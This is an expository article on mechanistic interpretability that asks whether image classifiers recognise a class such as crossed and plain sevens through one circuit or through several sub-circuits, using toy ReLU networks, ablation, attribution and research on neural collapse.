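# Does a neural network recognise a class by one internal circuit or by several?

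## Classifiers, activations and circuits

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. A good network trained on handwritten digits returns "seven" both for a plain seven and for one with a short bar through the stem, as people write it in most of Europe. It might do this with one internal mechanism that responds to whatever the two forms have in common, or with a separate mechanism for each form, with the results joined only near the end of the network.

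The question applies to any class, meaning any label that a classifier can output. The class "flamingo" includes both close-up portraits of one bird and distant flocks. A subgroup is a set of inputs within one class that share some variation, such as plain sevens, crossed sevens or distant flocks of flamingos. Subgroups are defined by the pictures, and the network may or may not have a separate part for each one.

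A horizontal bar through a seven can affect how a network classifies it. *Multi-Subspace Neural Network for Image Recognition* (2020) lists errors made by its digit classifier, and every seven in the list that was mistaken for a two has such a bar. These errors probably occur because the bar resembles the bottom stroke of a two.

### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image reaches the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel. The digit classifier in *Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture* (2026) has a typical small layout: 784 inputs for an image of 28 × 28 pixels, a middle layer of 128 units, and 10 outputs, one per digit. Each unit in the middle layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive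 sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The result h is the unit's activation for that image. The 128 activations form a vector, which changes from image to image while the weights stay fixed. Larger networks stack many such layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its input.

The output layer computes one more weighted sum for each class, called the class's logit. To make the logits easier to read, the digit classifiers in *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) apply softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the ten outputs sum to one and can serve as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the label is the class with the largest logit.

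The labels a network produces don't show whether it recognises a class by one circuit or by several. Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit for "seven" is 2A + 2B, where A and B are the activations of two ReLU units. In a network with a shared design, unit A responds to the top stroke and slanted stem that all sevens have, so A = 3 and B = 0 for both plain and crossed sevens. In a network with a split design, a plain seven gives A = 3 and B = 0, while a crossed seven gives A = 0 and B = 3. The logit is 6 in every case, so the two networks produce the same labels and probabilities and differ only in their activations.

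In a real network, any two images, even two plain sevens in different handwriting, activate somewhat different sets of ReLU units, so a difference in activations does not by itself show that the network uses two mechanisms.

Three collections of images recur in research on the subject:

- MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and the examples in *Measuring inter-cluster similarities with Alpha Shape TRIangulation in loCal Subspaces (ASTRICS)* (2021) include sevens with a crossbar.
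- The ImageNet challenge data, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe, consist of more than a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one label out of 1,000 object classes.
- MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, holds 202,599 face images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes marked for each image.

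The labels differ in how much they record about subgroups. MNIST labels give only the digit, so a researcher who wants the crossed sevens has to find them. Some ImageNet classes have subcategories in the hierarchy the organisers drew them from, but the challenge labels don't include these. With CelebA, a researcher can train a network on one attribute and use the other 39 to split each class into known subgroups.

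### What a circuit is

The usual name for an internal mechanism of this kind is a circuit. The term owes much of its present use to an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, who had spent thousands of hours examining individual units, largely in an ImageNet classifier called InceptionV1. They put forward three claims, which they themselves labelled speculative:

1. The basic unit of a neural network is the feature, a single unit or a weighted combination of units in one layer that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear.
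2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these circuits rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues regarded their evidence for the third claim as anecdotal. For the second they offered worked cases, one of which closely resembles the split design. InceptionV1 has to tell apart more than a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its units respond to dog heads. Over three layers, they traced two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, each with weights that suppress the other. Later units respond to both orientations. They call this pattern "unioning over cases", and they found it surprising because the network could have used a cruder detector that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

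The case is suggestive but limited. It concerns a feature in the middle of the network, not a whole class, and some connections bypass the left and right pathways. The evidence came mainly from reading the weights, and an experiment to edit them was still only planned when the essay appeared. The essay also describes units that respond to several unrelated things, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a single unit can belong to more than one circuit.

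Since then the definition has shifted from whether people can understand the part to what the part can do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph, a small share of the network's components and connections, that by itself achieves much of what the whole network achieves on a task. The full graph is a diagram of the network in which the nodes are components and the edges are the connections between them. In a small digit classifier the nodes might be single units. In a transformer, the design behind most language models and many recent image classifiers, they are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the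 diagram, select the edges and measure performance.

A class circuit is a circuit extracted from examples of one class to explain how the network recognises that class. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a "crocodile" circuit made up of filters for scales, sharp teeth and long snouts, and the units that connect them in later layers.

### Ablation, sufficiency, necessity and attribution

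Researchers test whether a part of the network matters by removing it and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. In the split design above, setting B to zero on a crossed seven lowers the logit for "seven" from 6 to 0. Zero can be an unnatural value for a unit that is nearly always active, so many researchers instead substitute the unit's average over many images (mean ablation) or its value on another image (resampling ablation). If B averages 0.5 across the dataset, mean ablation leaves the logit at 1. Researchers may find a different circuit for the same network and task if they use a different replacement value.

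Ablation can test whether a circuit is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the split design, unit A is sufficient for plain sevens, which keep their logit of 6, but not for crossed sevens, whose logit drops to 0. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is ablated. Unit A is necessary for plain sevens, because their logit is 0 without it.

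A unit can be sufficient for a label without being necessary. Suppose A and B are both 3 for an image of a seven, giving a logit of 12, while no other digit scores above 4. With either unit ablated, the logit is still 6 and the label is still "seven", so each unit is sufficient but not necessary. Real networks also have this kind of backup, so an ablation that leaves the label unchanged does not prove that the network wasn't using the ablated part.

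An ablation that harms performance on one task may harm other tasks just as much. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. These components were important for nearly every task. Circuits of individual MLP units were more specific to their task, but less consistent from one extraction to the next. A test of necessity therefore also needs to measure how removing the same part affects other inputs.

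Attribution is a score for how much a unit, connection or pixel contributed to a particular output. For the last layer, the calculation is exact. On a crossed seven in the split design, unit B contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the logit and unit A contributes 2 × 0 = 0. Earlier units act through later ReLUs, so their contribution is harder to isolate. One could ablate them one by one and rerun the network each time, but this is slow when there are many units. The common shortcut is to multiply the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes, by the change in activation that ablation would cause.

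The shortcut approximates a nonlinear function with a straight line. If a later ReLU unit is off, the gradient through it is zero, even if a larger change would switch it on. A refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between a neutral state and the actual one. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether such approximations are good enough. This is a reason to use attribution to choose candidates and ablation to check them.

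### How researchers extract a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers generally choose a behaviour, collect inputs that show it, and represent the network as a graph. They then score the components or connections, keep a small share of them, ablate the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. One simple method ranks units by mean activation and keeps the top fraction in each layer. Other methods instead search for a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks each connection as kept or ablated.

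Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, applied the procedure to image transformers. For each ImageNet class they used 128 photographs, excluding any that the network misclassified. They paired each photograph with a corrupted copy, in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. Their method goes through the network's connections in sequence and replaces each one's value with its value from the corrupted copy. If this barely changes the logit of the correct class relative to its competitors, the method removes the connection. In ViT-B, a standard network, the remaining circuits gave near-perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the connections. This is strong evidence that each circuit is sufficient for the images of its class taken together.

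Besides accuracy, a common measure is the faithfulness score, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one, G is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with the circuit ablated too. If the gap is 10 in the full network, 2 with nothing kept and 8.4 with only the circuit kept, the score is (8.4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.8. Researchers typically take the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target score of about 0.8. They may also check that the circuit has no superfluous parts (minimality) and is missing no relevant ones (completeness).

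### Why the examples are pooled

Nearly all of this work starts from a pool of examples, partly because a circuit extracted from one photograph of a bird could reflect the lighting or a branch in the background as much as the bird. Averaging over many photographs reduces the influence of such incidental details. Researchers also have a theoretical reason to look for the computation that the examples share. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, the field rests on the hypothesis that networks generalise by reusing the same computation across many inputs.

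The standard method computes an attribution score for each connection on each example, averages the scores across examples, and builds one circuit from the averages. The averaging is a problem because the method doesn't check whether the examples depend on the same connections. Suppose 10 out of 100 images of the digit 7 have a crossbar. A connection that scores 1 on every image has a mean of 1, while one that scores 5 on the crossed sevens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, so a strict cut-off will discard it. The resulting circuit could fail on every crossed seven and still be 90% accurate across all 100 images. If 50 of the sevens are crossed, the mean rises to 2.5 and the connection is kept, but the circuit may then contain two mechanisms without showing which connections belong to which.

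Rai and colleagues produced this second outcome on purpose. They gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an equal mixture of two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object a text had placed in which box. Circuits extracted from one task alone did badly on the other. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. The circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, where the box circuit scored 0.60. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A pooled circuit can therefore score highly on the usual test while combining parts that serve different inputs, so a high score for a "seven" circuit is compatible with both the shared design and the split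 design.

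## What it means for one class to have several sub-circuits

The shared design and the split design are two extremes. A network could produce the label for a class in at least four ways:

1. One mechanism serves all inputs, so the same units produce the logit for every member of the class.
2. A shared core serves the whole class, and each subgroup also has a branch of its own.
3. Each subgroup has a separate mechanism, and the mechanisms meet only in the sum that forms the logit.
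4. Different inputs use different units, but the change from one input to the next is gradual, so the class has no natural groups.

A sub-circuit is a part of the network that is causally responsible for recognising one subgroup of a class but not the others. Ablating it must damage recognition of that subgroup and leave recognition of the rest of the class largely intact, so a part that merely responds to the subgroup doesn't qualify. By this definition, a network with a single mechanism has no sub-circuits, while a network with branches or separate mechanisms has one for each subgroup they serve. If the mechanism changes gradually across the class, the number of sub-circuits depends on where a researcher sets the boundaries.

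### Two networks with the same outputs

To see the difference in a toy example, suppose three binary features describe every image: t is 1 if there is a top bar, s is 1 if there is a stem, and c is 1 if there is a crossbar. A seven is any image with t = s = 1, and a network labels an image "seven" if its logit is above 0.

Network A has two units, one for plain sevens and one for crossed sevens (the letters A and B now stand for whole networks):

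P = ReLU(t + s − c − 1)
X = ReLU(t + s + c − 2)
logit = P + X

Network B has one unit, which takes no account of the crossbar:

U = ReLU(t + s − 1)
logit = U

| t | s | c | Image | P | X | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | crossbar only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | stem only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | stem and crossbar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
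| 1 | 0 | 0 | top bar only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | top bar and crossbar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | plain seven | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | crossed seven | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two networks have the same logit for all eight inputs but respond differently to ablation. In network A, setting P to zero lowers the logit to 0 for a plain seven but leaves it at 1 for a crossed one. Setting X to zero does the reverse, so network A has two sub-circuits. In network B, setting U to zero removes the response to both kinds of seven, and there is no other component to ablate. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations are observationally equivalent but differ under intervention.

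The result depends on dividing the sevens by whether they have a crossbar. If a researcher had divided them by stroke thickness instead, ablating P would have impaired recognition of the plain sevens in both groups, and neither P nor X would have looked like a sub-circuit. Failing to find sub-circuits for one set of subgroups therefore doesn't rule them out for another.

The difference between A and B can matter in practice, because they agree only on the eight inputs in the table. For a faint seven with a fainter crossbar, say t = s = 0.75 and c = 0.5, P and X are both 0 while U is 0.5, so network B still labels the image "seven" and network A doesn't.

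Real networks can also produce the same output with very different internals. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each generate a single picture, such as a skull, by computing a colour for every pixel position. Some came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and others from stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The pictures matched, but the networks trained by gradient descent had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured representation, in which separate parts of the network handle the same concept in different contexts. They contrast this with a unified representation, in which the network reuses one mechanism for the concept.

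Network A is fractured in this sense and network B is unified. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fracture makes networks generalise poorly where training examples are sparse, as network A does on the faint seven. Their evidence comes from small image generators, so it does not show how often image classifiers split a class. They only hypothesise that the same is true of large models.

### Two activation clusters and one mechanism

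If we add a second unit, V = ReLU(c), to network B and give it an outgoing weight of zero, the logit becomes U + 0 × V. The outputs stay the same, but the activations change. A plain seven now has the activation vector (U, V) = (1, 0) and a crossed seven has (1, 1). Any reasonable clustering algorithm would put the two kinds of seven in separate clusters, yet the network still recognises both through U, and ablating V doesn't change the output for either.

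The distance between the clusters doesn't show whether a network has one mechanism or several. In network A, the two kinds of seven have activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.4 apart. If V were ReLU(10c), the clusters in network B would be 10 apart, even though network B has only one mechanism.

A classifier with ten classes could easily have units that are idle for one of them. For example, a detector for horizontal bars might help recognise other digits but have a weight of zero on the logit for "seven". It would respond to every crossed seven without contributing to the score for "seven", although it could still affect the label by raising the logit of another digit.

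### Branches from a shared core

A third network, C, keeps U and V in its first layer and adds a second layer that makes use of both:

Q = ReLU(U − V)
R = ReLU(U + V − 1)
logit = Q + R

A plain seven gives Q = 1 and R = 0, a crossed seven gives Q = 0 and R = 1, and everything else gives 0 for both. The outputs again match those of networks A and B. Ablating U, the shared core, makes the network miss both kinds of seven. Ablating the branch Q makes it miss only the plain ones, and ablating the branch R makes it miss only the crossed ones.

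Network C has the same first-layer activations as network B with its idle unit, so examining only that layer cannot show whether the network goes on to treat plain and crossed sevens differently. Ablating V doesn't show this either, because the logit stays at 1 for both kinds of seven. In network C, the logit is unchanged because crossed sevens now pass through Q, the branch for plain ones. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged may therefore have redirected the input to a different sub-circuit.

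Branches that later rejoin seem to be common among the features of real image classifiers. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) takes its main examples from InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier with the mirrored dog-head pathways. The early layers contain families of units that detect the same thing at different rotations, including one family of ten curve detectors. In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs become more common, and some dog-head units come in versions for short and long snouts. Later units often combine the members of a family into one detector that ignores the variation. The researchers found at least some such families in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

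Early edge and curve detectors are families of features, and a class may depend on many features at once. Still, a large classifier is unlikely to have completely separate mechanisms for two subgroups of a class, since both would use these same detectors. If a class has several sub-circuits, they more plausibly branch from a shared core.

### Gradual change

The crossbar can also be partly present. Let c be any number from 0 to 1, such as the bar's length as a fraction of its full length. For a seven with t = s = 1, network A then has P = 1 − c and X = c. The logit is always 1, but as the bar gets longer, P contributes less of it and X contributes more. At c = 0.5 each unit contributes half, and ablating either one reduces the logit to 0.5.

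If people wrote sevens only with a full crossbar or with none, network A would have two clear sub-circuits. If crossbars of every length were equally common, the same network, with the same weights, would have no natural boundary between sub-circuits. The number of sub-circuits therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the network. A clustering algorithm told to find two groups would return two in both cases.

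Curve detectors in InceptionV1 behave this way. When Olah and colleagues rotated images that strongly activated one detector, its activation gradually fell as that of the detector for the next orientation rose, and this continued around the full circle. One could test a class similarly by lengthening the seven's crossbar in small steps and measuring the effect of each ablation at each step. A steady change in the effect would suggest a continuum, while an abrupt one would suggest groups, provided that the intermediate images still looked like sevens that could have appeared in the training data.

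### Why activation patterns are too fine a criterion

ReLU networks offer another possible definition of a circuit, one that at first looks more exact. A ReLU unit is on when its activation is above zero and off otherwise. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) define an activation pattern as a record of which units are on. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. No unit switches within a region, so the network computes a single linear function there, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

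In Network A, a plain seven turns on only P, and the logit is t + s − c − 1. A crossed seven turns on only X, and the logit is t + s + c − 2. The crossbar has a weight of −1 in the first formula and +1 in the second. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, therefore treat each region as a separate linear subnetwork. One could go further and call each subnetwork a circuit.

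The problem is that a network can have a very large number of activation patterns. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives an upper limit of k^N patterns for N units whose activation functions have k straight pieces. A ReLU has two pieces, so a layer of 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Deep networks produce far fewer than this limit. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions on flat slices through the input space of networks trained on MNIST. The number of regions on a slice was roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for 60 units, and training changed it little.

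Even this reduced number is enough to give almost every image a region to itself. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often training images share a pattern. If n images occupy m regions, their redundancy ratio is

(n − m) / n

which is 0 when every image has its own region and close to 1 when nearly all the images share a few. For a range of standard architectures trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the ratio was almost zero. Only very narrow networks had a high ratio. By this criterion a network would have nearly as many circuits for "seven" as there are sevens in the training set, and a circuit found on one image would say almost nothing about the next.

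He and colleagues also found a ratio of almost zero on MNIST in an untrained network. Such a network has no mechanism for recognising sevens, so the uniqueness of the patterns can't be evidence of one.

Some differences between patterns don't affect the output either. In network B with its idle unit, a plain seven has U on and V off, while a crossed seven has both on, but the logit is t + s − 1 in both cases. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions from linear regions, the areas where the network computes one linear function. Several activation regions can merge into one linear region. Counting linear regions would exclude the idle unit's effect, but it wouldn't reduce the total much, because Hanin and Rolnick prove that most activation regions of a typical network have different linear functions.

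Different functions can still be very similar. Black and colleagues point out that two neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one unit, so the network treats inputs in both regions almost identically unless that unit has unusually large weights. They propose treating groups of nearby regions, rather than single regions, as meaningful. In InceptionV1, they found slightly fewer region boundaries, for a given distance, between the activations of two images of the same class than between those of two images of different classes. The difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. The proposal is sensible, but it leaves open how similar two functions must be to count as one mechanism. Ablation gives a usable answer here, since two groups of inputs have different sub-circuits only if removing some part of the network affects them differently.

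### How similar the active subnetworks are within a class

Almost every image has its own pattern, but the patterns are far from random. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) studied them in networks where only some units are active for any one input. Their examples include ReLU networks, in which each unit in effect competes with a fixed value of zero, and networks in which small groups of units compete with one another. They suggested that such a network is a "model of models" that switches between many overlapping subnetworks, with similar inputs activating similar subnetworks.

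To test this on MNIST, they trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers and recorded which of the 1,000 units in its last hidden layer were active for each of the 10,000 test images. They mapped these patterns with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The map had ten distinct clusters, one for each digit. Two images of the same digit had much more similar active subnetworks than two images of different digits. The same layer of an untrained network showed no visible structure.

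The patterns alone classified the images about as well as the network's own output. Srivastava and colleagues discarded the activation values and gave each test image the label most common among the training images with the closest patterns. This produced 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's output. The patterns lost more information on harder data such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There, a network in which groups of units compete had an error rate of about 34%, compared with about 44% when only its patterns were used.

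These results show that members of a class mostly activate the same units near the output. This pattern could come from a single mechanism for each class or from two mechanisms that share most of their units. Srivastava and colleagues looked for the ten digits, not for groups within a digit, so plain and crossed sevens could have formed two groups unnoticed inside the cluster for seven. They also didn't remove any units, so we don't know whether the units that differed affected the label.

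In five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that nearly every image had its own pattern of active units in the first layer, while more and more images shared patterns in the higher layers. How divided a class appears when we compare active units therefore depends on the layer.

### A definition of a class circuit by gates

Recent work on class circuits starts from sufficiency instead. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) defines the circuit for a class as the minimal sub-network that is sufficient to predict that class correctly. To find it, the method freezes the network and attaches a gate to each channel, which is the set of outputs that one filter produces across the image. A gate with a positive value g leaves its channel on, and any other value switches the channel off. The method then adjusts the gates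 for 300 steps to minimise

L = classification error + 0.01 × Σ σ(g)

where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) rises from 0 to 1 as g increases. The second term is a small charge for each open gate, so a channel stays open only if closing it would cost more in errors. A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of σ to decide which way to move each gate.

For the toy networks, this definition would give the circuit {P, X} in network A and {U} in network B. Both circuits would score perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. Only {P, X} contains sub-circuits, and detecting them requires ablating P and X separately and scoring plain and crossed sevens separately.

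Such a circuit can leave out a rare subgroup, just as it can when researchers average attribution scores. If closing X's gate adds 2 to the error on each crossed seven and removes a penalty of about 0.01, the method keeps X only if crossed sevens make up more than roughly 0.5% of the images.

The experiments used federated averaging, in which several copies of a network train on separate data and a server repeatedly averages their weights. One network was trained this way on CIFAR-10, with the classes very unevenly divided among the copies. Its ten class circuits each used between 24 and 47 of the 448 gated channels and reached at least 99.9% accuracy on their own class, even for "cat" and "deer", which the full network never recognised. The paper concludes that working circuits for these two classes had survived and that the full network failed to route inputs through them. But accuracy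 was measured only on images of the circuit's own class, so a gated network that labelled every image "cat" would also reach 100% on cats. High sufficiency on one class is therefore weak evidence of a working circuit unless the circuit also rejects images of other classes.

Ablating the circuits shows that some classes have more than one route to the label. Ablation left almost no correct answers for nine of the CIFAR-10 classes, but 28% of birds were still classified correctly. In a similar network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 81.3% on bags and from 98.5% to 85.8% on ankle boots. The paper attributes this to backup pathways. The averages don't reveal whether most bags have two working routes or whether certain kinds of bag never depended on the extracted circuit. Only the second possibility would point to several sub-circuits, and testing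 it would require accuracy figures for each kind of bag.

### From activation clusters to sub-circuits

Researchers often begin with activations, because these are easy to record and don't require subgroup labels. To get from there to the claim that a class has several sub-circuits, an argument needs four premises:

1. The activations of the class form groups.
2. The groups differ in what drives the logit.
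3. Different components of the network carry that difference.
4. Removing those components harms one group only.

None of these follows from the ones before it. For example, the idle unit V shows that activations can form two groups even when the same thing drives the logit in both.

Groups can also differ in which features drive the logit even when the same component computes it for all of them. For example, a network could have the single unit W = ReLU(2t + 2s + c − 3), whose activation is the logit. The logit is 1 for a plain seven, 2 for a crossed seven and 0 for everything else, so the network's labels match those of networks A, B and C. Removing the crossbar from a crossed seven lowers the logit from 2 to 1. An attribution method would correctly show that the crossbar contributes to the logit for crossed sevens and not for plain ones. But both kinds depend on W, and no part of the network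 serves only one of them.

A network may use different components for different subgroups of a class without needing those components to assign the label. Suppose the logit for "seven" is U + P + X, where a plain seven gets 1 from U and 1 from P, and a crossed seven gets 1 from U and 1 from X. Ablating P lowers the logit for plain sevens from 2 to 1 and doesn't affect crossed sevens, but every seven keeps its label. Whether the ablation counts as harmful therefore depends on whether the researcher measures the logit or the accuracy.

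Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, by making a shared unit look specific to one group. Suppose the logit for seven is 3 on plain sevens and 1.5 on crossed sevens, and the strongest rival digit has a logit of 1 on both. A shared unit contributes 1 to the seven logit in each group. Removing it lowers the logits to 2 and 0.5, so the network misclassifies only the crossed sevens. The unit then looks like a sub-circuit for crossed sevens, but they fail only because their logit was closer to the rival's. A test of the fourth premise should therefore report the change in each group's logit as well as the change in accuracy.

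The fourth premise comes closest to the definition of a sub-circuit. A researcher who already knows the subgroups, for instance from the attribute labels in CelebA, can test it without clustering, by using attribution to choose components and then ablating them. When the subgroups are unlabelled, clustering can suggest where to look, but it can miss real sub-circuits. In networks like A, only two units respond differently to plain and crossed sevens, and in a layer of 128 units, ordinary variation in handwriting could easily hide that difference.

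## How much variation within a class a trained network keeps

The first premise is that the activations of a class form groups, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Training usually minimises cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If p = 0.99 for both a plain seven and a crossed seven, each adds about 0.01 to the loss, however similar their activations are. The loss therefore does not directly push the network to separate the two kinds of seven or to merge them.

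### Neural collapse

One well-known result suggests that networks merge the variants within a class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports on 480 classifiers trained on seven image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The classifiers used three standard designs, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Training lasted 300 or 350 passes (epochs) through the training images and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on them. During this late stage, the activations in the last layer before the logits moved closer and closer to their class mean.

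Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. It also affects how the classes relate to one another: the class means end up equally far apart, and the network in effect gives each image the label of the nearest class mean. To track the variation within classes, they used the measure

NC₁ = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where C is the number of classes. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which records how far activation vectors lie from the mean of their own class. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, which records how far the class means lie from the overall mean. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, the matrix counterpart of dividing by a number, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The measure is thus roughly the spread within classes divided by the spread between them.

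Suppose the last layer has a single unit and there are only two classes, sevens and ones. The unit's value is 9 for plain sevens and 11 for crossed sevens, and it is −1 for half of the ones and 1 for the other half. (The unit has no ReLU, so its value can be negative.) The class means are 10 and 0, the within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 25, so NC₁ = 1/25 ÷ 2 = 0.02. If further training moves the sevens to 99 and 101, the between-class variance rises to 2,500 and NC₁ falls to 0.0002, but the plain and crossed sevens are still 2 apart and a threshold at 100 separates them. NC₁ can therefore be near zero while variation within classes remains, because it measures that variation relative to the differences between classes.

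Even complete collapse in the last layer wouldn't rule out several sub-circuits. Suppose we feed the two units of network A into another unit, S = ReLU(P + X), and use S as the logit. Plain and crossed sevens both give S = 1, so the last layer has no variation within the class. But ablating P still makes the network miss only the plain sevens, because the two mechanisms are in the previous layer.

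### When collapse occurs

Papyan and colleagues measured the spread on training images, and researchers disagree about whether new images collapse too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, a 2022 reply, reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones. But a 2021 study by Galanti and colleagues, cited in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023), found that collapse extends to test images and even to new classes.

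Recent theory gives one reason to expect the two sets of images to become more alike as training sets grow. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves an upper limit on the gap between the within-class variance of the training images and that of the population they come from. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the class, so four times as many images halve it. The paper also analyses collapse as a process that can advance independently of the training loss, so a researcher has to measure the spread directly rather than infer collapse from a very low loss.

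The amount of variation left within a class also depends on how long the network is trained. According to *MahaVar* (2026), which uses the geometry of collapse to detect unfamiliar inputs, complete collapse requires training to continue long after the network reaches zero errors, although the trend towards it appears earlier and in many network designs.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for neural collapse in networks trained for the standard number of epochs. They used two text datasets and two image datasets with known subgroups. The image datasets were CelebA, with hair colour as the label, and Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They found that collapse either didn't occur or would need longer training, although they had expected the activations to collapse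 onto class means dominated by the common subgroups, at the expense of rare ones such as blond men. Neural collapse is therefore better understood as a tendency of long training than as the usual state of a classifier.

### Styles within ImageNet classes

Researchers studied variation within classes well before the work on collapse. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, examined an early ImageNet network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They noticed that classes such as "orange" and "pool table" include photographs in drastically different styles. The network labels them all correctly, and the researchers asked how its later layers represent them.

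Researchers clustered the activations for a class in the last layer before the logits. The clusters differed in the scale, angle, colour, condition or content of the object. To visualise each cluster, they generated an image designed to give the class a high logit with only the units active for that cluster switched on. The images showed recognisably different versions of the object.

The network can keep such styles apart and still label them all correctly. Wei and colleagues point out that if two activation vectors in this layer both give "orange" the highest logit, so does any weighted average of the two. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so averaging two vectors also averages their logits. The label "orange" therefore covers one continuous region of activation vectors, and different styles can lie close together or far apart within it.

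In another experiment, Wei and colleagues switched off a random half of the units in two fully connected layers before generating an image. Switching off different halves produced different poses, species, layouts or scales, while changing the random starting image had less effect. This suggests that different sets of units can raise the same logit through different styles, which is close to what the split design predicts. However, the evidence is mostly selected pictures, and the experiment used generated images rather than testing how ablation affects the network's response to photographs.

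### Variation and test accuracy

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, put numbers on this variation across more than 500 networks. Their simplest measure uses a unit's pre-activation, the weighted sum before the ReLU. For each unit and each class, they calculated

r = σ_class / σ_all

where σ_class is the standard deviation of the pre-activation over the training images of that class and σ_all is its standard deviation over the whole training set. They averaged r over the 30 units with the highest values for each class, and then over the classes. If a unit had a standard deviation of 2 on sevens and 1 on all digits, r would be 2. If it had the same value for every seven, r would be 0. One unit that they plot has a ratio of 2.47, so it varied far more within a single class than across the dataset.

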